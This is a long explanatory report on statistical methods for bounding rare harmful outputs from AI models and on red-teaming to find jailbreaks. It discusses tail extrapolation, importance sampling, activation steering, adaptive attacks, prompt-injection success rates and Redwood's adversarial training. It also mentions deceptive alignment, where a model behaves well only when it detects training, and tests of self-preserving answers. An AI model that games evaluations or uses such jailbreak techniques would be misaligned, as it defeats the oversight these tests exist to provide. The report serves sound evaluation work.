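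Waymo, which runs a taxi service in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate for human drivers on similar surface streets. Its vehicles had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 estimated for human drivers. They had 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, or 55 fewer than estimated for human drivers over the same distance.

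That last result implies about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The exact 95 percent interval around 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and even at the top of that interval, Waymo's rate would be about 15 percent of the human one. The evidence is strong despite the small count because the difference is so large. The 20 percent improvement in Kalra and Paddock's table would have been much harder to detect.

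Some types of crash are still too rare to show whether Waymo's rate differs from that of human drivers. Waymo reports 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against 13 expected for human drivers, and 19 secondary crashes of that severity, against 30. It does not mark either difference as statistically significant. In Atlanta it had no crashes with a serious injury or death, a reduction of 100 percent, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles. A fleet with the same rate of these crashes as human drivers would have had none there about 15 percent of the time.

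Waymo also does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, as Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over those 271 million miles, so even a perfect record would have fallen just short of the 275 million miles required. Waymo's record is not perfect, because in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell into the road and died after another car hit him, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The Waymo vehicle may not have been at fault, but the rate for human drivers includes deaths regardless of fault, so this one has to be counted too.

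Waymo's results have some independent support. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the institute found 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers.

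The comparison also depends on the benchmark. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, points out that the average human driver includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo adjusts its own benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but says no perfect comparison is available.

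Waymo obtained this evidence by operating the service, mostly after it had decided that the cars were safe enough to carry passengers. A developer can learn a chat assistant's failure rate in the same way if the failures are visible and the public can tolerate them while the data accumulate. Neither condition holds when the failure is giving a user instructions for a nerve agent, which would not generate a report as a car crash does.

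### Prompts that share a template

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and a test suite often contains fewer independent trials than prompts. Test writers commonly write a few dozen templates and produce several variants of each. If a model handles one variant well, it will probably handle the others well too, so an evaluator learns less from another variant than from a new template.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

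design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 1.1 percent instead of 0.57 percent. With 25 prompts per template and the same correlation, the design effect is 3.4.

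Kaur warns that this is only an approximation, because the Clopper-Pearson interval requires a whole number of independent trials. A better method is a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate and these rates vary around an average. For 52 templates with ten prompts each and a correlation of 0.1, that model gives an upper bound of about 0.8 percent, so the design effect overcorrects here. If the variants of a template always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 52 independent trials and the bound would be 5.6 percent.

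Repeated samples from one prompt have the same problem. In the Claude 2 test, the model gave harmful responses in about half of its samples for one prompt, while most prompts produced none that the graders flagged. An evaluator who treated all 1,640 responses as independent would get a bound that was much too tight. Real traffic is also correlated, because one person may send the same request fifty times. Sampling users first and then one conversation from each avoids most of this correlation, but it gives a rate per user, in which heavy users count for less than they do in the traffic.

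### Mistakes by the grader

The language models that grade responses make mistakes. Let s be the share of real failures that the grader catches and f the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. The rate of flagged responses is then:

s · p + f · (1 − p)

A clean result is weaker evidence of a low failure rate when the grader misses some failures. If the grader catches a fraction s of failures and flags nothing in n trials, the evaluator has a bound on s · p, where p is the failure rate. The bound on p is 3/(n · s). With a grader that catches 60 percent of failures, 520 prompts with no flagged failures support a bound of about 1 percent instead of 0.57 percent.

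False alarms cause more trouble as failures become rarer. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 responses and the grader wrongly flags one acceptable response in 1,000. Among 100,000 responses, the grader will flag about 100 acceptable ones and at most about 10 real failures. People can check the roughly 110 flagged responses in a day or two and remove the false alarms, but they cannot search the nearly 99,900 others for failures the grader missed. They can estimate s by giving the grader known failures, provided that these resemble the ones the model would produce.

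Kaur notes that a stricter judge, which also flags borderline responses, finds more failures and can make a category common enough to measure. This helps an evaluator tell safe models from unsafe ones if unsafe models also give more borderline responses. The stricter judge does not tighten the bound on the rate of the original failure. If no response in 520 contains even partial instructions for a nerve agent, the upper bound for complete instructions is still 0.57 percent, unless the evaluator has separate evidence about how often responses with at least partial instructions contain complete ones.

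### When the test inputs differ from real use

A test with no failures limits the failure rate in deployment only under an assumption that links the two distributions. For example, if no input is more than c times as common in deployment as in the test, the failure rate in deployment is at most c times the rate on the test distribution. With c equal to 10, a run of 520 prompts with no failures supports a bound of 5.7 percent in deployment. No finite c covers inputs that the test could never have contained, such as questions about a feature that the developer adds later.

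Evaluators can check part of this by comparing test prompts with real ones, as Kaur did for AdvBench and HarmBench. By some of Kaur's measures, the two suites were about as far from each other as from ordinary queries, so passing both does not show that a model is safe on prompts that fall between them. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that would allow the same comparison for hostile traffic, and considers building one a higher priority than enlarging the existing suites.

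### Testing on replayed traffic

A developer that already runs a service can avoid much of the mismatch by testing on its own traffic. It takes a random sample of stored conversations, removes personal details, cuts each one off just before the assistant's last reply and has the new model write that reply. OpenAI calls tests of this kind "production evaluations". They also contain fewer artificial details that might let a model recognise a test, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and behave better than usual.

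The linking assumption is now that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. This is plausible for a small update but less plausible for a model with new abilities, because people will use them. The earlier replies in each replayed conversation also come from the old model. If the new model would have answered an early question differently, the user might not have asked the later ones.

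Agents are harder to replay. An agent that edits files or sends emails needs an environment that responds to its actions, and the developer cannot let it repeat those actions on a customer's real account. The developer therefore has to simulate the environment, often by using another language model to produce the result of each action. Developers can also simulate users this way to generate whole conversations. Both methods bring back some of the mismatch that replay was meant to remove. For example, a simulated user may be more patient or articulate than a real one.

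An advantage of replay over a public test suite is that the developer can check its predictions by comparing the failure rate on replayed conversations, recorded before release, with the rate on new traffic afterwards. The comparison is imprecise for rare failures. If 10 of 100,000 replayed conversations end in a failure, the 95 percent interval runs from about 5 to 18 per 100,000, so a later rate of 15 would be consistent with the prediction. If none does, the upper bound is 3 per 100,000, which would still allow 30,000 failures a day across a billion daily conversations.

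Agreement between the two rates is also weaker evidence when the same grader produced both. A grader that cannot recognise a certain kind of failure will miss it both before and after release, so the prediction will look accurate.

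## Estimating failures too rare to show up in a sample

The average-case claim about nerve agents is that the chat assistant's failure rate is at most 2.7 × 10⁻⁸. An evaluator who only counts failures would need about 170 million trials without a failure to support it. Counting takes so many trials because each one shows only whether the response failed, not how close it came to failing. Researchers have tried to learn more from each trial, either by measuring how likely a failure was even when none occurred, or by making failures more common and then correcting the estimate to account for the change.

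### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues start from each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model gives a harmful response to it. These probabilities vary enormously between queries. If an evaluator measures them for 1,000 queries, the highest few indicate how quickly the risk rises towards the extreme end of the distribution, even if no sampled response was harmful.

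The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, from −2.6 at one in a million to 0.4 at one half. The double logarithm spreads out the tiny probabilities and guarantees that any forecast converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. Now let ψ be the score that only one query in n reaches. For the riskiest queries, Jones and colleagues assume a straight-line relationship:

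log(1/n) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set by ordinary least squares. The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. Solving for ψ gives the forecast for a larger n:

ψ = −(log n + b)/a

(The paper prints −b where this formula has +b. That appears to be a sign error, since it doesn't follow from the line before it.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distributions. In the Gumbel family, the upper tail shrinks exponentially, which makes the logarithm of the share a straight line. A language model's scores may not belong to this family. Jones and colleagues argue that they do by analogy with scaling laws, in which a model's error falls predictably with more training, because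 trying more queries is a little like optimising harder. The analogy is a reason to try the line, but trust in it should depend on how accurate the forecasts are.

Suppose the 1-in-100 query fails with probability 10⁻⁶ and the 1-in-1,000 query with probability 10⁻⁴. This tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by two-thirds, and on the fitted line each further tenfold increase does the same.

| Query | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
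|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 6.5% |

A developer who sampled one response to each of 1,000 such queries would almost certainly see no failures. But among 100,000 queries, the developer should expect one query to fail in about 1 of every 60 attempts.

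The researchers use the same line to forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as one half. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of n queries gets one response. Of the three, aggregate risk is closest to the average-case claim.

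### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that its developers had tuned to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries for each question. The researchers discarded queries that contained the key word of the answer, then measured how likely four models were to reply with one particular harmful sentence. A single pass through the model gives this probability without sampling. From evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

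The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal model, which extrapolates from the mean and spread of all the scores instead of the top ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude for the tail method and 2.4 for the log-normal model.

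The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, even though 72 percent of them were within a factor of ten. The other 28 percent must therefore have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Increasing the evaluation set from 100 queries to 1,000 cut the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

The direction of the error also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The tail method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal fit. The gap was even wider for behaviour frequency, where the average error was 0.8 orders of magnitude for the tail method and 3.7 for the log-normal fit.

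Harmful help can take countless wordings, so one fixed sentence is a crude stand-in for it. The researchers therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or 500 responses to each of 10,000 queries and checking for the key word anywhere in the response. Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude. This test was probably easier, because 100 responses reveal little about probabilities below 1 percent. In a further test on non-hostile inputs, the researchers varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit.

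All of these tests drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same distribution. The simulated attackers also wrote their queries without seeing how the model had answered earlier ones. Jones and colleagues name both as assumptions and say that real adversaries may adjust. They give no uncertainty ranges for their forecasts, so a forecast of 1.7 percent is not an upper confidence bound.

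The method also works only if the risk rises gradually. In the earlier example of a model that always fails on one input in a million and never on anything else, the ten riskiest of 1,000 ordinary queries would contain no trace of the trigger, so a line through their scores would not predict the failure. Extrapolation is better suited to failures that come from a general weakness, such as imperfect refusal training, than to those that come from an isolated fault or a deliberately planted trigger.

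For the chat assistant, extrapolating from 1,000 queries about nerve agents to the 365,000 expected in a year would be a 365-fold increase, which is within the range the researchers tested. The evaluator would still need the probability that each query elicits the failure, and two chemists have to judge whether a response counts as one. Sampling responses until the failure appears would bring back the original problem, because the failure may be too rare to show up in a sample.

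### Making failures common on purpose

Importance sampling is a standard technique for rare events. The evaluator draws inputs from a different distribution, Q, in which failures turn up often, and gives each input a weight that cancels the distortion. If F(x) is 1 when input x causes the failure and 0 when it does not, then:

P(failure) = the average of F(x) · D(x)/Q(x) over inputs drawn from Q

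Suppose one input in a million fails under D. In 65,536 draws from D, the evaluator would most likely see no failures. If Q makes every failing input 10,000 times as common, about 655 of the same number of draws from Q will fail. Each counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, so the estimate is still about one in a million.

Choosing Q is the hard part, because the evaluator needs a rough idea of where the failures are before estimating how common they are. If the draws from Q never hit a failing input, the estimate is zero even if such inputs exist.

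Researchers studied rare failures in other AI systems before they studied them in language models. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato and colleagues used an adversarial approach to find catastrophic failures. Jones and colleagues cite this paper as earlier work on autonomous driving. In 2019, Webb and colleagues studied rare failures of image classifiers.

Wu and Hilton (2024), at the Alignment Research Center, tested methods for this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used small language models with one, two and four layers, which always output their most probable next token. The inputs were random strings from eight artificial distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish word fragments. A model counted as failing when it output a particular target token, which was harmless in itself. To learn the true probabilities,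 they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution, then picked target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method had a budget of roughly 65,536 runs, usually too few for random sampling to produce the target even once.

They tried two forms of importance sampling. In one, Q raises the probability of each input token separately, according to how strongly that token pushes the model towards the target. The other takes a random walk through inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring replacements that push the model closer to the target, so it can also make use of combinations of tokens. Its steps come from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that people use to find jailbreaks.

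### Extrapolating from a model's activations

Wu and Hilton also tested activation extrapolation, which uses a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally on the way to its output) instead of searching for failing inputs. In their main version, quadratic logit decomposition, they recorded the final activations for 65,536 ordinary inputs and split each into a component along a direction that favours the target token and a remainder. They then combined every component with every remainder to get about 4.3 billion synthetic activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

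The recombination is valid if the two parts vary independently. Wu and Hilton constructed them to be uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. As a simple baseline, they also fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score of any token.

The table shows each method's typical error as a factor, calculated from the log-scale squared errors that Wu and Hilton report. The fixed guess is the best single number for all the target tokens in a distribution.

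| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed guess | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Bell curve | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, token by token | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling performed best at every model size. The random walk did better with the larger models, probably because their behaviour depends more on how tokens interact. But the best method at each size was still typically off by a factor of four to six. The comparison also makes all the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice, because each method's estimates were rescaled using the known probabilities of other target tokens, which an evaluator facing a real rare failure would not have.

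Wu and Hilton are still interested in activation extrapolation, and they explain why with SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into a 256-bit string. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 value of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given string, so importance sampling would return zero. But treating the output as random gives an estimate of about 1 in 2²⁵⁶ for the probability of that string. If a language model had an equally hard-to-find trigger, only a method based on the model's internal workings could estimate its probability.

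Quadratic logit decomposition is still far from doing this. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, its accuracy improved at first but then levelled off below that of importance sampling. This suggests that the independence assumption is the main obstacle.

### Estimating how often one prompt fails

The models in those experiments always gave the same output for the same input. A chat model that samples its responses has an elicitation probability for every prompt, and the tail method uses these probabilities as data. Angell and colleagues estimate them by applying importance sampling to the model's outputs instead of its inputs.

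The method first creates an unsafe version of the model by activation steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs. For harmful requests, the steering partly removes the component of the activations associated with refusing. The method then samples responses from the unsafe version and weights each harmful one by the probability that the original model would write that exact text, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. The sum of these weights, divided by the number of responses sampled, estimates the original model's elicitation probability.

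Stronger steering yields more harmful responses, but the original model may hardly ever write them. A few samples with large weights then dominate the estimate and make it unstable. The researchers keep the steered model close to the original by blending their next-token probabilities and by switching to the original model after the first part of a response. They choose the settings using a tenth of the queries.

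On the StrongREJECT requests, estimates from 1,000 samples of the unsafe version generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples, and the researchers report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples across their benchmarks. They could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would give an evaluator only about a 5 percent chance of seeing such a failure. The reduction was larger for sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, than for made-up facts, because sycophantic answers were rarer.

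Because the estimates took less computation, the researchers could compare many wordings of the same request. In one case, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³ after an ordinary rewording. Nobody could check the lower figure by repeated sampling, but the higher figures are easy to test. For 100 of the requests, the researchers took the one wording out of 25 with the highest estimate and sampled 100 responses to it from each model.

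| Model | Harmful answer to original wording | Harmful answer to riskiest rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% of requests | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |

A precise estimate for one wording therefore says little about the topic. Angell and colleagues address this by estimating the probability for many queries and then forecasting for new ones. If G(τ) is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is:

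1 − G(τ)ⁿ

They estimated G from 30 percent of the 7,725 reworded requests and reliably predicted the risk on the other 70 percent. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts wordings of the same request in both groups, and the larger group was only a little over twice the size of the smaller one. Because they took G directly from the observed values, the formula gives zero risk above the highest value in the evaluation set. Forecasting beyond that value requires something like the line fitted by Jones and colleagues. Their method could in turn use these estimates in place of its fixed sentences.

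Activation steering requires access to the model's weights, so an outside evaluator who can only send prompts cannot use it. Grader mistakes can also distort the estimate more than they would distort a simple count. An ordinary refusal is at least as likely from the original model as from the unsafe version, so it usually has a weight of 1 or more. If the true probability is 10⁻⁴ and the grader wrongly flags one such refusal among 500 samples, the estimate rises by at least 0.002, or 20 times the true probability.

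### When overestimating is the safer mistake

The best estimator for a rare failure depends partly on which mistakes the evaluator can tolerate. Wu and Hilton mainly scored their estimators with the Itakura–Saito loss, which is r/u − ln(r/u) − 1 for a true probability r and an estimate u. This loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they had to rescale the estimates first.

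Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace it with a more general loss:

loss = ∫ (t − r) · (t + δ)^(−α) dt, integrated from r to u

The small constant δ keeps the loss finite when u is zero, so the researchers can score the raw estimates. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes an underestimate relative to an equally large overestimate. The loss penalizes the two about equally when α is 1.5, and it closely matches Itakura–Saito when α is 2. For any α, the loss is lowest when the estimate equals the true probability, so an estimator can't improve its score by deliberately shifting its answer up or down.

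Another new estimator works on activations and uses multilevel splitting, which replaces one very rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. The procedure starts with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs and keeps the 40 percent that come closest to producing the target token. It copies these until there are 2,000 again, shifts the copies slightly at random without letting them fall back below the cut-off, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each step. At 40 percent a step, it takes about 23 steps to reach a probability of 10⁻⁹.

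Parulekar and Liu tested the new estimator on the same small models and input distributions. Without rescaling, both forms of importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets and lost much of their earlier advantage. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new estimator did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the new estimator did worse than quadratic logit decomposition, which tends to overestimate.

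A developer deciding whether to release a model that might explain nerve agents would probably want the estimator that errs on the high side. But its estimates would not be upper confidence bounds, because an estimator that tends to overestimate on test cases could still underestimate the failure in question.

Estimates for the rarest targets are also hard to score. At a true probability of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion runs produce about four successes, so the reference value has a standard error of nearly 50 percent. The splitting method also uses a simplified statistical model of the activations and may count activations that no real input could produce. Parulekar and Liu say that their method estimates risk and does not formally certify safety.

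All of this evidence comes from models with at most four layers and a single output token. Parulekar and Liu also describe a 2026 paper by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues that is closer to the reasoning in the SHA-256 example. Its method uses no samples, instead calculating how activations spread through a network. It can outperform sampling on rare events, but so far it applies to wide networks with random weights, not to trained language models.

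### From a small average to the worst input

A sufficiently small failure rate also limits the worst case. The failure rate is the sum of D(x) · p(x) over all inputs, and no single term can exceed the total. For every input x that has some probability under D, it follows that:

p(x) ≤ P(failure) / D(x)

The worst-case claim for the chat assistant allows an elicitation probability of at most 10⁻⁵. If an attacker's best prompt makes up 10⁻¹² of D, the evaluator could confirm that the prompt stays within this limit by showing that the overall failure rate is below 10⁻¹⁷.

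Wu and Hilton similarly connect rare-output estimation to worst-case performance. Their hardest case is deceptive alignment, in which a model looks for signs that it is still in training and behaves well only when it finds them. They suggest designing an input distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input at least a small probability, then estimating whether the model would ever act catastrophically on it. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could not meet it by accident.

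The models in the experiments have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. If D gives equal weight to every sequence of 30 tokens, each sequence has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴¹. To show that no sequence causes a failure, the evaluator would have to rule out failure rates that small. No feasible amount of sampling could do this. A method that reasons about the model's internals might in principle, but it would have to give a guaranteed upper limit, and existing methods give only estimates, which are sometimes too low.

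Wu and Hilton suggest that developers could also train the model to lower such estimates. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding inputs that cause the failure and training on them, as developers already do in adversarial training. With activation extrapolation, developers might be able to reduce the probability of failures nobody has found yet.

For now, these methods give evaluators a more precise average-case estimate, but its meaning still depends on D. An evaluator can bring D closer to hostile use by filling it with machine-written attacks, as Jones and colleagues did. The forecast then covers attackers who write prompts in the same way, but not one who adjusts each prompt in response to the last refusal, because the evaluator did not sample from the prompts that this attacker will end up using.

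## Searching for inputs that make the system fail

A worst-case claim usually covers far too many inputs to test them all, so evaluators try to refute it by searching for one input that breaks the limit. For the chat assistant, this would be a conversation that gets it to explain how to make a nerve agent more often than once in 100,000 attempts. If evaluators find no such conversation, readers need to know who searched, with what access, for how long and among which kinds of input to interpret the result.

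### Setting up the search

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, sets out a five-step process for developers in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. Developers first state what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they have in mind, and what they assume about those attackers. For example, a usage policy that forbids cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards stop users from carrying them out with the model. Developers then describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular retests, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. AISI wants outsiders to gather the evidence or check it.

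CSET likewise treats the threat model as the choice that shapes all the others in red-teaming, which it compares to testing a bank vault. A bank worried about burglars might give its testers lockpicks and rope, while one worried about con artists might give them personnel files. If the testers can't break in with lockpicks, the bank still doesn't know whether a con artist could talk an employee into opening the vault.

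The chat assistant's worst-case claim is about a chemistry graduate with one ordinary account and 1,000 attempts. Testers who know no chemistry might not recognise a useful answer, and testers with only 50 attempts might stop too early. Testers' access to the model also matters because it determines how much they can learn from a failed attempt.

| Access | What the tester gains | Who else has it |
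|---|---|---|
| Chat only | The model's replies and any notice that a filter blocked the message | Anyone with an account |
| Token probabilities | A measure of how close a failed attempt came to working | Customers, if the developer's interface provides them |
| Weights | The means to calculate which changes to an input make a failure more likely | Anyone, if the developer has published the weights |
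| Fine-tuning | The ability to retrain the model, which may weaken its refusals | Customers, if the developer offers fine-tuning |

More access usually makes the search faster. But a person with only a chat window may be unable to exploit a flaw that testers found using the model's weights, so the testers should try to reproduce it through the public service. Access can also change after the test. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists a new fine-tuning service and the discovery of new ways around safeguards among the developments that can affect what users get out of a model.

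Testers also have to decide which safeguards to leave switched on. AISI distinguishes system safeguards, which stop a user from getting harmful output, from access safeguards, which keep dangerous users out. If the developer gives testers accounts that it will never suspend, they can measure only the system safeguards. Developers may also offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, therefore recommends a separate assessment for each major deployment. It also recommends publishing how often the safeguards block harmless prompts, since a search for harmful output would find none if a filter blocked every message.

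### People, programs and attackers who adapt

Programs can try far more inputs than people can. CSET examined 23 red-teaming tools, 18 of which could test a model directly. Some run a fixed set of prompts built around a fixed threat model, while others provide a framework for which testers write the prompts and code. More than half of these tools use a language model to judge the responses, but CSET found nothing in their documentation about how reliable those judgements are.

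People may find failures that programs miss. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), human testers attacked defended models over several messages. They succeeded on more than 70 percent of the harmful behaviours in the HarmBench suite, whereas the reported success rates for automated single-message attacks on the same defences were below 10 percent. Because the human attacks also used longer conversations, the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from using people. The defences tested are also now more than two years old.

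Whether the attacker adapts to the defence probably matters more than whether a person or a program does the searching. The developer may already have trained the model on attacks like those in a fixed set. By late 2025, researchers had repeatedly found that defences which passed tests on fixed sets of attacks failed against attackers who adapted to the defence.

Finally, testers have to choose whether to stop at the first failure they find, after a set number of attempts, or when the time or money runs out. One failure is enough to refute a worst-case claim, but stopping there gives a poor estimate of how hard the system is to break. If failures turn up at random at a constant rate and a team finds its first after ten hours, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average time to find a failure runs from about 3 hours to nearly 400. For a useful estimate, several teams have to search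 separately, or one team has to continue until it has found many failures.

### What a search covers

To interpret a search, readers need to know which harms, attack types, languages, conversation lengths and tools the testers tried. A search only in English does not show whether the safeguards are weaker in Korean. A search that uses only the chat window does not test instructions hidden in an email that the assistant reads for its user.

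The research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models in July 2026 and gave an unusually full account of what its tests covered. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques for getting around safeguards, mostly from publications, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into complete attacks.

| Aspect | Covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|
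| Harm domains | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, cyber | Other kinds of misuse, and failures that don't involve misuse |
| Harmful requests | 360, with 72 in each domain | All other requests in those domains |
| Attacks | 1,500 combinations of the 67 techniques | More than 100 million other combinations, and techniques not on the list |
| Conversation | Messages fixed in advance, with at most one follow-up | Longer exchanges in which the attacker responds to the model |
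| Adaptation | None | Attacks that change according to how the target responds |

The list could not have been complete. Many of the techniques are optional additions to an attack, and each new addition can double the number of combinations. People also keep inventing techniques, and developers add features that create new kinds of input. Scale Labs' *Adversarial Robustness* ranked models on 1,000 human-written prompts covering many topics and tactics, but the prompts could not include tactics invented later. Scale Labs has marked that ranking as deprecated since January 2025.

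Two searches can agree on where a system is weak and still miss other weaknesses. FAR.AI assembled 1,000 attacks at random and had an experienced red-teamer design another 500. On the two models that proved vulnerable, both sets of attacks had most success in the same domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93. This suggests, as Timm and colleagues conclude, that the expert exploited the same weaknesses as the random attacks, but more effectively. However, both sets drew on the same 67 techniques, so their agreement is not evidence about weaknesses that only other techniques would expose.

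### Why effort is more informative than a success rate

An attack success rate depends heavily on which attacks the testers include. Adding 1,000 useless attacks to a list of 1,000 halves the success rate without making the model safer. FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.5 counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three-quarters of the requests in at least one domain. Of the random attacks, 6.3 percent were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77 percent of the expert-designed ones. The model was the same in both tests, so neither percentage alone describes its security.

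An attacker can discard the attacks that fail and reuse one that works, so the time, money or number of attempts needed to find a working attack is a more useful measure than the success rate. Evaluators can also compare it with the resources in a threat model, which they can't do with a success rate. If a typical attacker can spend a weekend, an attack that takes an hour to find is a serious problem, while one that takes a skilled team six months may be a tolerable risk.

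A success rate is more informative when reported with the number of attempts. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of 17 safety benchmarks, drawing on a community of more than 23,000 red-teamers. One benchmark measures how often attackers can manipulate a model through instructions hidden in content it processes. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rate of success within 15 attempts was 2.3 percent against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 percent against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

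If every attack on Gemini had the same independent chance of working, the 2.3 percent success rate within 15 attacks would rise to about 14 percent within 100. The actual rate could be lower if some test scenarios resist every attack, or higher if attackers learn as they go. A test limited to 15 attacks doesn't measure how often someone willing to make 1,000 would succeed.

Effort is an imperfect measure because it depends on the testers' skill, their tools and the price of using the model. A later team may need far less. Ten hours of an expert's work is also hard to compare with ten hours of computer time. The measure is therefore more useful when testers report who did the work and what they had to start with.

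### Redwood Research's attempt to prevent rare failures

An early example of measuring search effort comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on attacks could prevent even very rare failures. Christiano, whose account of low-stakes situations appears above, had proposed the project.

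The researchers chose a harmless task with a clear failure. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and a second model, the classifier, had to reject any continuation that introduced an injury to a character. The system failed if the classifier accepted a continuation that did. Contractors then wrote passages that fooled the classifier, and the researchers added these to its training data. They repeated this over three rounds. In the second, they expanded the first set with machine-written paraphrases, and in the third, they gave the contractors software to help them.

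The researchers measured how long contractors needed to find a passage that fooled the classifier.

| Average time to find one failure | Before training on attacks | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 20 minutes (95% interval 16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
| With the software | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

The training roughly doubled the effort required but made almost no difference on ordinary inputs. The researchers tested the classifiers on 100,033 ordinary passages, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original and final classifiers each missed two of the injuries, and a version from partway through the training missed three.

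The training may still have affected the ordinary failure rate. Halving the rate would have reduced the expected number of misses from two to one, a change that a test of this size can't reliably detect. The measurements of effort were much more sensitive because the contractors were looking for failures and found many.

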